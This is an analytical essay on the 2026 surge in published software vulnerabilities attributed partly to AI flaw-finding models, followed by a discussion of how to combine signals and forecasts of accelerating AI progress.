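Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) is a public dataset built from CVE records. It uses the standard severity scale from 0 to 10, on which scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high and 9.0 or more are critical. Epoch AI's main analysis includes only high and critical flaws published by 21 notable organisations, to avoid unreliable reports from less reputable sources. These organisations are 17 large vendors, such as Microsoft, Google and Apple, and four open-source organisations or projects: Linux, Mozilla, Apache and OpenSSL.

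Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, these organisations had never published more than about 490 severe flaws in a month. They published about 1,550 in June and about 2,500 in July, 3.2 and 5.1 times the old record.

Epoch AI originally put the old record at about 440, then raised it because organisations score and amend vulnerability entries after publication. It first reported that June's count was more than 3.5 times the old record, but the count was 3.2 times the revised figure.

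A separate count supports the size of the rise. Poleg's *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors* covers the same organisations except Amazon, and finds 2,363 severe flaws in July 2026, up from 433 a year earlier. It uses the severity scores that vendors gave their own flaws. The staff of the US National Vulnerability Database also score flaws, but they score roughly the same number each month, so a count based on their scores would stay flat however many flaws the vendors published.

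Epoch's analysis of the 21 organisations ends with July. Its table for all issuers continues to 21 November:

| Month of 2026 | All CVEs | High or critical | High or critical, same month of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,275 | 2,035 | 1,804 |
| February | 4,417 | 1,905 | 1,473 |
| March | 5,923 | 2,926 | 1,808 |
| April | 5,650 | 2,561 | 1,770 |
| May | 6,824 | 3,247 | 1,465 |
| June | 7,815 | 4,125 | 1,359 |
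| July | 9,757 | 5,422 | 1,667 |
| August | 12,252 | 7,045 | 1,499 |
| September | 14,924 | 7,749 | 1,570 |
| October | 17,004 | 8,491 | 1,718 |
| November, to the 21st | 12,087 | 5,986 | 1,245 (whole month) |

The number of severe flaws rose by about 30% a month in July and August, then by about 10% a month in September and October. Some of that slowdown may disappear as organisations score the 1,361 flaws from September that still have no severity rating. November's daily rate was close to October's, though the November figure already includes Microsoft's large monthly batch.

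Mother Jones' *AI helped find a critical bug affecting huge swathes of the internet* (2026) gives the only later figure for the big organisations alone. In October it reported about 600 critical flaws in a typical month, a figure read from Epoch's chart. Poleg counted 703 in July, so the critical count for these organisations may have stopped rising over the summer, though a figure read from a chart isn't enough to confirm this.

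*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the year's CVE total passed 100,000 by mid-November. In June, after the surge had begun, an international association of security response teams expected only about 66,000 for the whole year.

Comparisons over several years are less reliable than comparisons with 2025. In July 2022, 54% of the records in Epoch's table had no severity score, compared with 4% in July 2026. Some of the apparent growth in severe flaws since 2022 is therefore due to organisations scoring a larger share of records.

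### Whether AI caused the rise

Poleg notes that the big vendors' counts were already rising in February and March, before Anthropic's announcement. Mythos Preview could have contributed to the March rise, because Anthropic and a small outside group were using it by then and Chrome fixes some flaws within weeks. It could have contributed little to a rise in February, because Anthropic's staff had it for only the last few days of that month.

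Older models are a more likely cause of the early rise than Mythos Preview. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), Mozilla searched Firefox with both Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6, a model already on sale, and fixed 271 flaws for one release. AI agents could first find and confirm real flaws without human help in mid-2025, according to Lbath and colleagues. The evidence that AI raised the counts is therefore stronger than the evidence that Mythos Preview did.

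The best evidence that AI is the main cause comes from the vulnerability records that vendors and projects issue for their own software. They issued 2.8 times as many from January to October 2026 as in the same months of 2025. From 2019 to 2025, that number had never grown more than 1.3-fold in a year. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bug-bounty programmes, grew only 1.6-fold in 2026. Vendors had always been able to read their own code, so something must have made them much better at searching it or much more motivated to do so.

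Business Standard's *AI tools uncover record software flaws in tech sector, shows database* (2026) reports that a Chrome update in July fixed 433 flaws, compared with 11 in a similar update a year earlier, and that Google had found 401 of them. Chrome's engineering director credited better AI models and a corresponding investment. A company that assigns more staff and computing power to the search will find more flaws even if its model stays the same.

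Discoveries of old flaws also suggest a new ability. Where Lbath and colleagues could date the code, the monthly rate of recorded severe flaws at least ten years old was 6 to 11 times the 2025 rate between July and October 2026. Experts and automated tools had missed some of these flaws for years. The dates are known for most Linux kernel flaws but for only 2% to 3% of the rest, so this result covers a small part of all software.

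Changes in record-keeping explain some of the rise. Six issuers supplied two thirds of it, and two of them, GitHub and the security firm VulnCheck, have been adding records for old flaws, according to Help Net Security. Lbath and colleagues don't separate these old flaws from new discoveries.

An earlier change at the Linux kernel project shows how reporting rules can distort CVE counts. The project began issuing its own CVEs in February 2024 and then published thousands for fixes it had copied into older versions. This raised the counts for 2024 and 2025, which makes the 2026 increase look smaller. But someone using CVEs to track AI progress in 2024 could easily have mistaken that year's rise for a sign of it.

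More people are also looking for flaws. CVE records credited 10,326 different finders from January to October 2026, up from 3,987 in the same months of 2025. Of the credits, 70% went to people or groups with no earlier credit. Newcomers may be joining because AI tools let them find flaws, because the subject is in the news, or both. Epoch AI accepts that greater interest may explain part of the rise.

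Records that name an AI system as the finder increased from 268 in 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. But they made up only 2.4% to 2.8% of all records in each quarter of 2026, even as the monthly total nearly quadrupled.

This counts against the view that AI caused most of the growth. Suppose people find 4,000 flaws a month throughout the year, while the number AI finds each month rises from 1,000 to 13,000. AI's share rises from 20% to 76%. If finders named the AI system for a constant fraction of the flaws AI found, the share of records naming one would also almost quadruple.

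The most likely explanation is that the growth came mostly from vendors searching their own code, and vendors seldom name the tools they use. More than half of all records list no finder. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) reports that Google's threat analysts also think public data undercount flaws found by AI, partly because cloud companies often fix their own services without requesting a CVE.

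AI very probably caused a large part of the rise, but nobody has measured how large. A manager at VulnCheck said AI research is undeniably behind most of it, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). Lbath and colleagues, who had the records to test this, say AI's share has yet to be determined.

### What triage lets through

The public count also depends on how fast people can check and repair what AI finds. Anthropic's programme for giving partners access to Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing, published figures in May 2026 that show the bottleneck:

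| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | |
| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 7.6% |
| Confirmed as real | About 1,587 | 90.6% |
| Patched | 97 | 6.1% |

Only one in 237 possible flaws had a patch. The model's errors were a minor cause, since more than nine in ten reviewed findings were real. That rate may not hold for the 21,267 unreviewed findings, because reviewers may have started with the clearest or most serious ones. If they had begun on 7 April and worked at a constant speed until 22 May, they would have needed another 18 months at that speed to finish.

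By early November, Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,871 reports that an outside firm had reviewed and 3,216 that it sent directly. Maintainers had fixed 25% of the first group and 5% of the second. Lbath and colleagues compare these shares with those of other programmes:

| Programme | How maintainers receive the reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent | Selected reports | 94% of 87 |
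| OSS-Fuzz, automated testing from before language models | Built into the maintainers' own work | 71% of 23,907 within 90 days |
| syzbot, automated testing of Linux | In bulk | 26% of 8,387 within 90 days |
| Patch the Planet, an AI programme for open-source software | In bulk | 24% of 2,118 |

The programmes' reports differ in age and seriousness, so the comparison is rough. But syzbot's low share dates from before people used AI agents to search for bugs, which suggests that maintainers' time has long been the limit.

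When people are the bottleneck, the number of published flaws is roughly

the smaller of (real flaws found) and (flaws that people can check and repair)

Above that limit, a model that finds twice as many flaws adds almost nothing to the public count. The count can also fall when capability hasn't changed. Help Net Security notes that dips often happen because people were on holiday or ill. A flat CVE count in 2027 would therefore be poor evidence that AI had stopped improving.

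Vendors can raise the limit by searching their own code for flaws and fixing them, as Google did with Chrome. AI can also write the fixes, and Lbath and colleagues find that agents can now do this without help, though few programmes report how often the fixes are correct. A jump in CVEs could therefore mean that AI has become better at fixing flaws, even if its ability to find them has not changed.

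### Evidence from attacks

Counts of attacks avoid some of these problems because they measure harm rather than paperwork, but they are much smaller. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 11 May, reported the first zero-day attack tool that Google believed criminals had developed with AI. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers use before a patch is public. The criminals had planned to use the tool on a large scale, but Google may have prevented this by finding it first. Google inferred the use of AI from the style of the code and did not identify the model.

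In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) reported that attackers used 141 vulnerabilities from January to August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly average rose 1.7-fold, from 10.6 to 17.6. Only one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026 had been used in an attack. These statistics appear in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

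The number of zero-days grew less, from an average of 8 a month in 2025 to 11 in 2026. August alone had 22, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026). Without August, the 2026 average is about 9.4. Google thinks most of the growth in attacks came from flaws that vendors had already disclosed, possibly because AI helps attackers work out from a patch which flaw it fixes. If so, more disclosures can lead to more attacks even if attackers don't use AI to find new flaws.

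Other sources disagree about whether attacks have sped up:

| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, in Clubic | Median time from publication to first attack | 120 days in 2025, 80 in early 2026 |
| Recorded Future, in Business Standard | Average time attackers took to exploit a flaw | 72 hours in 2025, 24 in 2026 |
| Lbath and colleagues | Median time from record to official listing as exploited | 2 to 5 days every year since 2022 |

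Lbath and colleagues include only flaws that the US government listed as exploited within 90 days, so their median cannot reach the 120 days that VulnCheck found for 2025. Their measure would not detect attackers getting to older flaws sooner than before. Of the three measures, only theirs has several years of data, and it shows no trend.

Attacks can also take a long time to appear in statistics. By one older estimate, zero-day attacks lasted an average of 312 days before anyone disclosed the flaw. Google warns that its counts change as people discover past incidents. The low number of zero-days in early 2026 is therefore provisional and can't show that attackers had failed to use the new models.

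### Warnings from national agencies

In late March 2026, shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the head of France's cybersecurity agency, Vincent Strubel, warned that defenders were losing the battle over vulnerabilities. The big vendors' vulnerability counts had only just begun to climb. But his warning gave no date or quantity that anyone could later check.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave a more specific warning in May, when it published guidance titled *Preparing for a "vulnerability patch wave"*. Lbath and colleagues cite its advice to isolate systems that can't receive updates. Microsoft and Oracle both released record numbers of fixes in July. Oracle's update contained 1,449, compared with 309 a year earlier. Organisations that acted on the NCSC's guidance had about two months to prepare.

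The guidance came after Anthropic's announcement, so it gave no advance notice of the ability. Its forecast of many more patches could still be right even if AI improved no further, because the flaws already needed repair. By 22 May, Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, about five times as many as all issuers had published in January.

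In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA dropped its fixed deadlines for installing patches. It told organisations to first patch flaws that attackers were already using and machines that anyone can reach from the internet. This suggests that CISA no longer expected organisations to keep up with every patch.

Urgent notices about individual flaws come much later. In August, researchers using new AI models found a way to exploit the PHP flaw, according to Mother Jones. PHP's maintainers announced an emergency update on 20 October and released it the next day. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #84* reports that the US National Security Agency urged website owners to install it at once or go offline. The public learned of the flaw about two months after the models had helped find a way to exploit it, and Lbath and colleagues report that attackers had begun trying to exploit it before it became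 public.

### Which events each signal precedes

The 2026 signals came after the ability already existed, but some came before it was widely available. The table gives lead times in days for three events: Anthropic's first internal use of Mythos Preview on 24 February, the public release of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and the availability of the open-weight GLM-5.3 for anyone to download by 29 September. A monthly count can be read from the first day of the next month.

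| Signal and first readable date | Internal use | Public release | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| March CVE count for all issuers, 1 April | −36 | 69 | 181 |
| Google's report of an AI-developed attack tool, 11 May | −76 | 29 | 141 |
| June count for the 21 organisations, 1 July | −127 | −22 | 90 |
| Google's attack statistics, 30 September | −218 | −113 | −1 |

The 69 days in the first row would have been useful only to an analyst with a good reason to trust the March count. Suppose the rule was to raise an alarm whenever the monthly count of severe flaws exceeded the previous record by at least 25%. Applied to Epoch's table from January 2024 onward, this rule raises alarms in March, June, July and August 2026. It also raises one in May 2024, three months after Linux changed its reporting, and the count fell by almost half the following month.

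The March alarm may not have been visible at the time either. In the November version of the table, that month's count was 28% above the old record. On 1 April, before issuers and others had finished scoring the flaws, the increase could easily have been below the 25% threshold. The rise was unmistakable by June, but that was too late to warn of the release of Fable 5.

The lag is even longer for the ability to find flaws without human help. Lbath and colleagues date that ability to June 2025, or to August if they exclude results that only the developer has reported. The first alarm under this rule came seven to ten months later.

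The few records that name an AI finder may give earlier warning than the total number of records. Between July 2025 and September 2026, their number grew 8.8-fold a year (95% interval 5.3 to 14.8), and the growth started well before the total surged. But there were only about 22 a month in 2025, so one active company could have shifted the count. The count also rises whenever finders become more willing to credit their tools. Lbath and colleagues recommend that every record name the tool that found the flaw.

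## Forecasts and combined indicators

Someone who follows release dates, benchmark scores, coding-tool use and vulnerability counts still has to combine them into one estimate of whether AI progress has sped up. Several signals together can justify much more confidence than any one alone, but only if they don't all have the same cause.

### Counting the same evidence twice

If signals are independent, an analyst can multiply their likelihood ratios:

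odds after three signals = odds before × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × ratio 3

Independence here means that once we know whether the pace has changed, seeing one signal does not change the probability of the others.

An analyst might start with a 10% probability that the pace of AI progress has changed, or odds of 1 to 9. Three independent signals, each twice as likely if the pace has changed, would raise the odds to 8 to 9, a probability of about 47%. But the signals may all follow from one model release. The release shortens the interval between releases, and programmers try and pay for the new model, which raises coding-agent use and revenue. If every release has these effects, the rises in use and revenue add no evidence beyond the release itself. The combined likelihood ratio is then 2 instead of 8, and the probability is about 18%.

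Most real cases lie between these extremes. Suppose the release has a ratio of 2, and the rises in use and revenue that follow it are each 1.2 times as likely if the pace has changed as if it has not. The combined ratio is 2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 2.88, and the probability that the pace has changed is about 24%.

Analysts can identify overlapping signals by asking which ones would have been delayed if a company had postponed a model release by a month. The release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, for example, shortened Anthropic's release interval, set a record on the ECI and may have added to a surge of commits on GitHub. A postponement would have delayed all three effects, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence. The ECI score is still more informative than the release date because it shows how much better the model was.

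Forecasts that agree may not be independent evidence. Sarma and colleagues report that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for AGI, and they treat agreement between independent methods as a stronger signal. But they also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same mistakes. Optimistic forecasts also attract investment, so citing that investment as further evidence for the forecasts counts them twice.

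### The AI Futures Project's three anchors

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, combined three signals to forecast when an "automated coder" will exist. They define this as an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their model projects effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. To get a date, they need to know how much effective compute an automated coder requires, and they estimate this in three ways, which they call anchors:

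- Time horizon: they extrapolate METR's measurements to the task length that an automated coder would need. Nobody knows what that length is, or whether any finite length would be enough.
- Coding uplift: they estimate how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies and how fast that speed-up is growing.
- Revenue: they fit the leading developer's revenue to its capability, then guess what its revenue will be when an automated coder arrives. They expect growth to slow, so they assume five to seven times a year instead of Anthropic's recent ten.

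The AI Futures Project gives uplift the most weight, because it is clearer what uplift an automated coder would provide than what time horizon or revenue would correspond to one. In a simplified version of this method, the part of uplift above 1 grows exponentially:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift today − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, estimated that uplift was 2 in August, that the part above 1 doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would need an uplift of 20. The result is 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. Other values that he considered change the date a great deal:

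| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Basis for the changed value | Automated coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | Kokotajlo's own medians | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | Anthropic staff surveys, corrected for the jump at Mythos Preview | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | Low end of METR's trial results | April 2030 |

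Anthropic's staff surveys are weak evidence for a short doubling time. Reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the gain above 1 grew twelvefold. But the 1.25 is a median among the heaviest Claude Code users, while the 4 is a geometric mean from a later survey. Some of the growth may come from changes in who answered and how Anthropic averaged their answers.

All three anchors gave similar dates. Kokotajlo described the results as independent and became somewhat more confident. Their agreement is weaker evidence than independent results would be, because the model converts all three anchors into dates with the same projection of effective compute. If effective compute grows more slowly than projected, all three dates will be too early. Kokotajlo also chose the parameters for all three. He and his colleagues tried not to look at the results first, but they acknowledge that they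 may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views.

Kokotajlo added a fourth method, which compares actual events with the *AI 2027* scenario. The group estimates that progress has been 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario, and a pace of 75% would lead to an automated coder in mid-2027. This comparison also uses estimates of uplift, so it overlaps with the anchor that already had the most weight. Kokotajlo moved his forecast only one month earlier because of the comparison.

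His co-authors instead adjusted the model's results toward later dates. Eli Lifland did so to allow for mistakes in the model, because an earlier model had given December 2028 for a similar milestone and his own guess of 2030 now looked better. Brendan Halstead lowered the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60%.

### One report that moved many forecasts

Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic changed the group's forecasts far more than the new anchors had. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) concluded from the report that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, the chance of an effect that large by November had been less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

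They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. A company with such a system would do better relying on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

In one method, they ran the August model many times and kept only the runs that matched the 1.7. In half of those runs, the superhuman researcher arrived by February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

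Keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate treats that estimate as certain. Suppose a report like METR's would find a speed-up of this size 80% of the time if it were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. The likelihood ratio is then 8, which raises a starting probability of 4% to only 25%, so the discarded runs should still get most of the weight. But the surprising result may also mean that the 4% was wrong. If a better model had given 20%, the same report would have raised the probability to 67%. Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model but reached no firm conclusion.

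Several of the simpler extrapolations also rely on Anthropic's figures, such as its ratings of how much research Claude does and its staff's reports of uplift. Their rough agreement therefore depends heavily on one company's data.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the forecasters moved in the right direction but that some are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 below 50%. He also argues that many forecasters were making up for earlier failures to change their minds, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. METR's evidence overlapped with those accounts and largely confirmed them, so forecasters who already believed them should have changed their forecasts much less in response.

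### What Cotra would measure

Ajeya Cotra wants better signals rather than a better way to combine existing ones. According to Mogensen and Stockton's summary of her view, the most important signal is productivity inside the leading AI companies, because faster research there would be the first sign that AI was speeding up its own development.

Companies often report how much of their code AI writes, but Cotra would rather know the share of pull requests that AI has both mostly written and mostly reviewed. If AI writes 90% of a company's pull requests and reviews half of those without human help, Cotra's figure is 45%, and it can still double if people stop reviewing the rest. The figure therefore remains informative when the share of AI-written code has little room left to rise. But it would also rise if overworked engineers stopped checking, so a company should publish its error rate next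 to it.

Cotra would also track how much authority over higher-level decisions companies give to AI. This could be an earlier sign of a change in capability than any public product, because managers can hand decisions to a model that nobody outside the company has used. But it is harder to measure than pull requests, because companies don't keep a standard record of who made each decision.

She also wants larger randomised trials, including trials that companies run on their own staff. A company could give a new internal tool to randomly chosen teams first and compare them with the teams still waiting. That would avoid the main weakness of METR's second trial, because nobody would have to give up a tool they already relied on.

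### RAND's dashboard and the case for required reporting

The dashboard that Sarma and colleagues propose would summarise each company's tests against its danger thresholds, for instance for hacking, biological weapons and automated AI research, alongside the measures of AI research and agent use already described. They expect the analysis to resemble quantitative finance, with several statistical models taking in many kinds of frequently updated data and people adjusting the results. They suggest that plans assuming slow progress should be revised if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, or can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own.

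A fixed dashboard would go out of date quickly. To measure AI's contribution to research, Sarma and colleagues suggest tasks in the style of RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems from METR. A score of 0 matches the starting code, and a score of 1 matches human experts. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the best AI score had reached 1.13 by the end of 2025, several months before RAND published this proposal. The dashboard's maintainers would have to keep replacing the tasks and linking each new set to the old one, or the series would break whenever models caught up.

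The dashboard would also need signals with different causes. A chart of release counts, model downloads and revenue would often count the same launch three times, even though it might look more thorough. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* describes OpenAI's perplexity figures as a proposed measure for pacing AI development. These figures could help because they reflect pretraining, while revenue depends mainly on finished products.

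AI companies hold most of the useful figures. Chan and colleagues argue that policymakers should consider requiring companies to report key indicators in a standard form to governments and outside auditors, and should fund independent measurement. They point out that existing mandatory rules either don't properly cover companies' use of AI in their own research or don't specify which indicators to report. Without a standard form, a company could change its definitions and make an indicator rise or fall for reasons unrelated to AI.

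Cotra doubts that confidential reports to a government would be enough. A small agency with few technical staff might not interpret the data fast enough or persuade anyone else to act, and the indicators are so new that they still need open scientific debate. She compares this to trying to contain COVID-19 if only governments had seen the infection data. She also considers having a third party publish an industry-wide average, but so few companies build the strongest models that readers could guess which company's figures had changed.

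Outside evaluators with access to a company could supply some of the missing information. Mowshowitz notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI has announced it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, as Anthropic did with METR. The evaluators' reports would let analysts compare the two companies, provided the companies don't remove the most important figures.

### The signals around Mythos Preview, by date

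Claude Mythos Preview is the best case for comparing the signals, because Anthropic disclosed that internal use began on 24 February 2026. The table shows the number of days of warning before that date and before 9 June, when the public could first use a model of the same class, Fable 5.

| Signal | First readable | Warning before internal use | Warning before public availability | What an outsider could learn |
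|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 26 March | −30 | 75 | That a larger and stronger kind of model existed |
| March vulnerability count, all issuers | 1 April | −36 | 69 | That severe flaws had increased, but not why |
| Announcement and limited access | 7 April | −42 | 63 | Scores on named tests |
| METR's risk report for February and March | 19 May | −84 | 21 | An outside view of risks in the months when internal use began |
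| Public release of Fable 5 | 9 June | −105 | 0 | Whatever customers could test themselves |
| June vulnerability count, 21 organisations | 1 July | −127 | −22 | That severe flaws had reached about three times the old record |

None of these signals came before internal use. The announcement was the most useful for anyone preparing for public availability, because it gave nine weeks' notice and included measurements. It also made the leak redundant, so an analyst who counted both would have counted the same model twice. Every lead time in the fourth column would be 22 days longer if measured to 1 July, when access to Fable 5 returned after the export controls.

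More apparent warnings are easy to find in hindsight. On 6 April, 64 days before Fable 5 came out, Anthropic announced that its revenue run rate had passed $30 billion. But customers were mostly paying for older models, since Mythos Preview wasn't on general sale. Revenue would probably have grown almost as much without Mythos Preview.

One case cannot establish a hit rate. If a signal has come before every one of n independent events, the lowest hit rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

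lowest plausible hit rate = 0.05^(1/n)

If leaks preceded all the model releases observed, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the share of such releases preceded by a leak is 5% for one release and 74% for ten. The leak about Mythos Preview is therefore compatible with nineteen out of twenty such models arriving without a leak. Even ten hits would leave the false-alarm rate unknown. To estimate that rate, an analyst would also have to collect leaks about models that turned out to be ordinary or never appeared.

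### How forecasters fared

In 2025, several prominent forecasters moved their expected dates for AGI later. Kokotajlo moved his from about 2027 to about 2030, and in October the programmer Andrej Karpathy said AGI was a decade away. Wiblin recalls that GPT-5 was exactly on trend but felt like a flop. He made a video to explain why the expected dates had moved later, and the mood reversed just as he finished his research.

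The reversal followed the success of Claude Opus 4.5 with programmers. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by spring Kokotajlo had moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland had made a change of similar size. Wiblin brought his AGI forecast forward by about a year in the first half of 2026. These forecasters changed direction when agents became useful, although the benchmark trend had not changed. Their change doesn't prove the longer forecasts of 2025 wrong, because AGI has not arrived.

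Forecasts of test scores are easier to check. At the start of 2025, 421 people, many of them junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, predicted how the year would end. Epoch AI gives these results:

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
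| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (difficult mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters predicted most benchmark scores well but revenue badly. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8 times. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as people who expected it later. Success in predicting next year's scores is therefore weak evidence that someone is right about when human-level AI will arrive.

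Other groups were much too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a late-2025 survey on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

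The forecast missed, but by less than it sounds. According to a note below the institute's post, GPT-5.2 solved five problems on a test that had only 15, so each problem is worth almost seven percentage points. Earlier models had already solved three of the problems between them, though none had solved more than one.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel also underestimated time horizons. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events) and the public gave median forecasts of 3 to 3.5 hours for METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. Mythos Preview had reached about 4 hours by the spring. The experts didn't expect 8 hours until 2030, although at one doubling every four months the horizon would reach that length within the year.

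*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but their predictions for the next six months mostly came true within six to 18 months. Todd had expected a score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but the best score was 94% by September.

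Todd gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought of gains in low scores as adding percentage points, when low scores grow roughly by multiplication. A rise from 2% to 4% about doubles the odds of a correct answer, so a score of 10% would have to rise to almost 20% to match it, whereas Todd had thought of 12% as equivalent.

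These failures aren't independent either. The same models produced most of the surprising scores, so a forecaster who underestimated one faster trend could miss ten questions for that reason alone. The record is good evidence that forecasters should have expected faster progress in 2025 and 2026, but weak evidence that they will underestimate it next time. Some older evidence does support a lasting bias. Sarma and colleagues cite Jacob Steinhardt's experiment from 2021 to 2023, in which professional superforecasters underestimated benchmark progress even in the second year. The crowd on the forecasting site Metaculus was among the best calibrated.

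### Whether the signals exaggerate

Forecasters can underestimate progress on benchmarks even while benchmarks make AI look more useful than it is. Naam compared time horizons estimated from capability scores with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, Google's systems handled real tasks of about nine minutes and OpenAI's handled tasks of about 16 minutes, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards for unclear or impossible tasks. The horizons estimated from scores were 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

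METR had expected a large gap because it times skilled people who are new to the code, and an expert who knows the code may work up to ten times as fast. That would still leave a factor of three or four unexplained. If the whole gap, a factor of 33, stayed constant, it would act as a delay of about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. Benchmarks could then still give early notice that progress was speeding up.

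The gap that Naam found at OpenAI grew, which is more damaging because it suggests that tests overstate progress as well as ability. But staff may give AI messier tasks as it improves, which would hold down its success rate on tasks of any given length. Four months of data from one company is not enough to decide between these explanations.

Wiblin's examples from outside software also support the sceptics. On Vending-Bench 2, in which models run a simulated vending machine, final balances rose from about $1,000 to $10,000 in a year, but the designers think a good human player could make over $60,000. The bank balance of a real café in Stockholm managed by an AI fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The loss is weak evidence because most new cafés with human managers fail too, but the AI also ordered 120 eggs for a café with no way to cook them. Wiblin knows of no test that shows whether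 AI is improving faster on tidy tasks or on messy ones.

Revenue is the strongest evidence that AI models are improving on more than tests, because customers spent far more than even optimistic forecasters predicted. But programmers account for much of that spending, and programming is where the tests and the training are best. High revenue is therefore compatible with slow progress in other work, such as running a café.

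The sceptical reading of Mythos Preview has held up less well. In July, Wiblin tentatively called it a single jump because Anthropic's pace seemed to return to normal in the two months after its release, but METR's later estimate pointed to a lasting acceleration. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, whereas METR attributes most of it to AI. Both sides accept that Anthropic's measured progress sped up, but if spending is the main reason, the faster pace will last only as long as Anthropic can keep increasing its budget.
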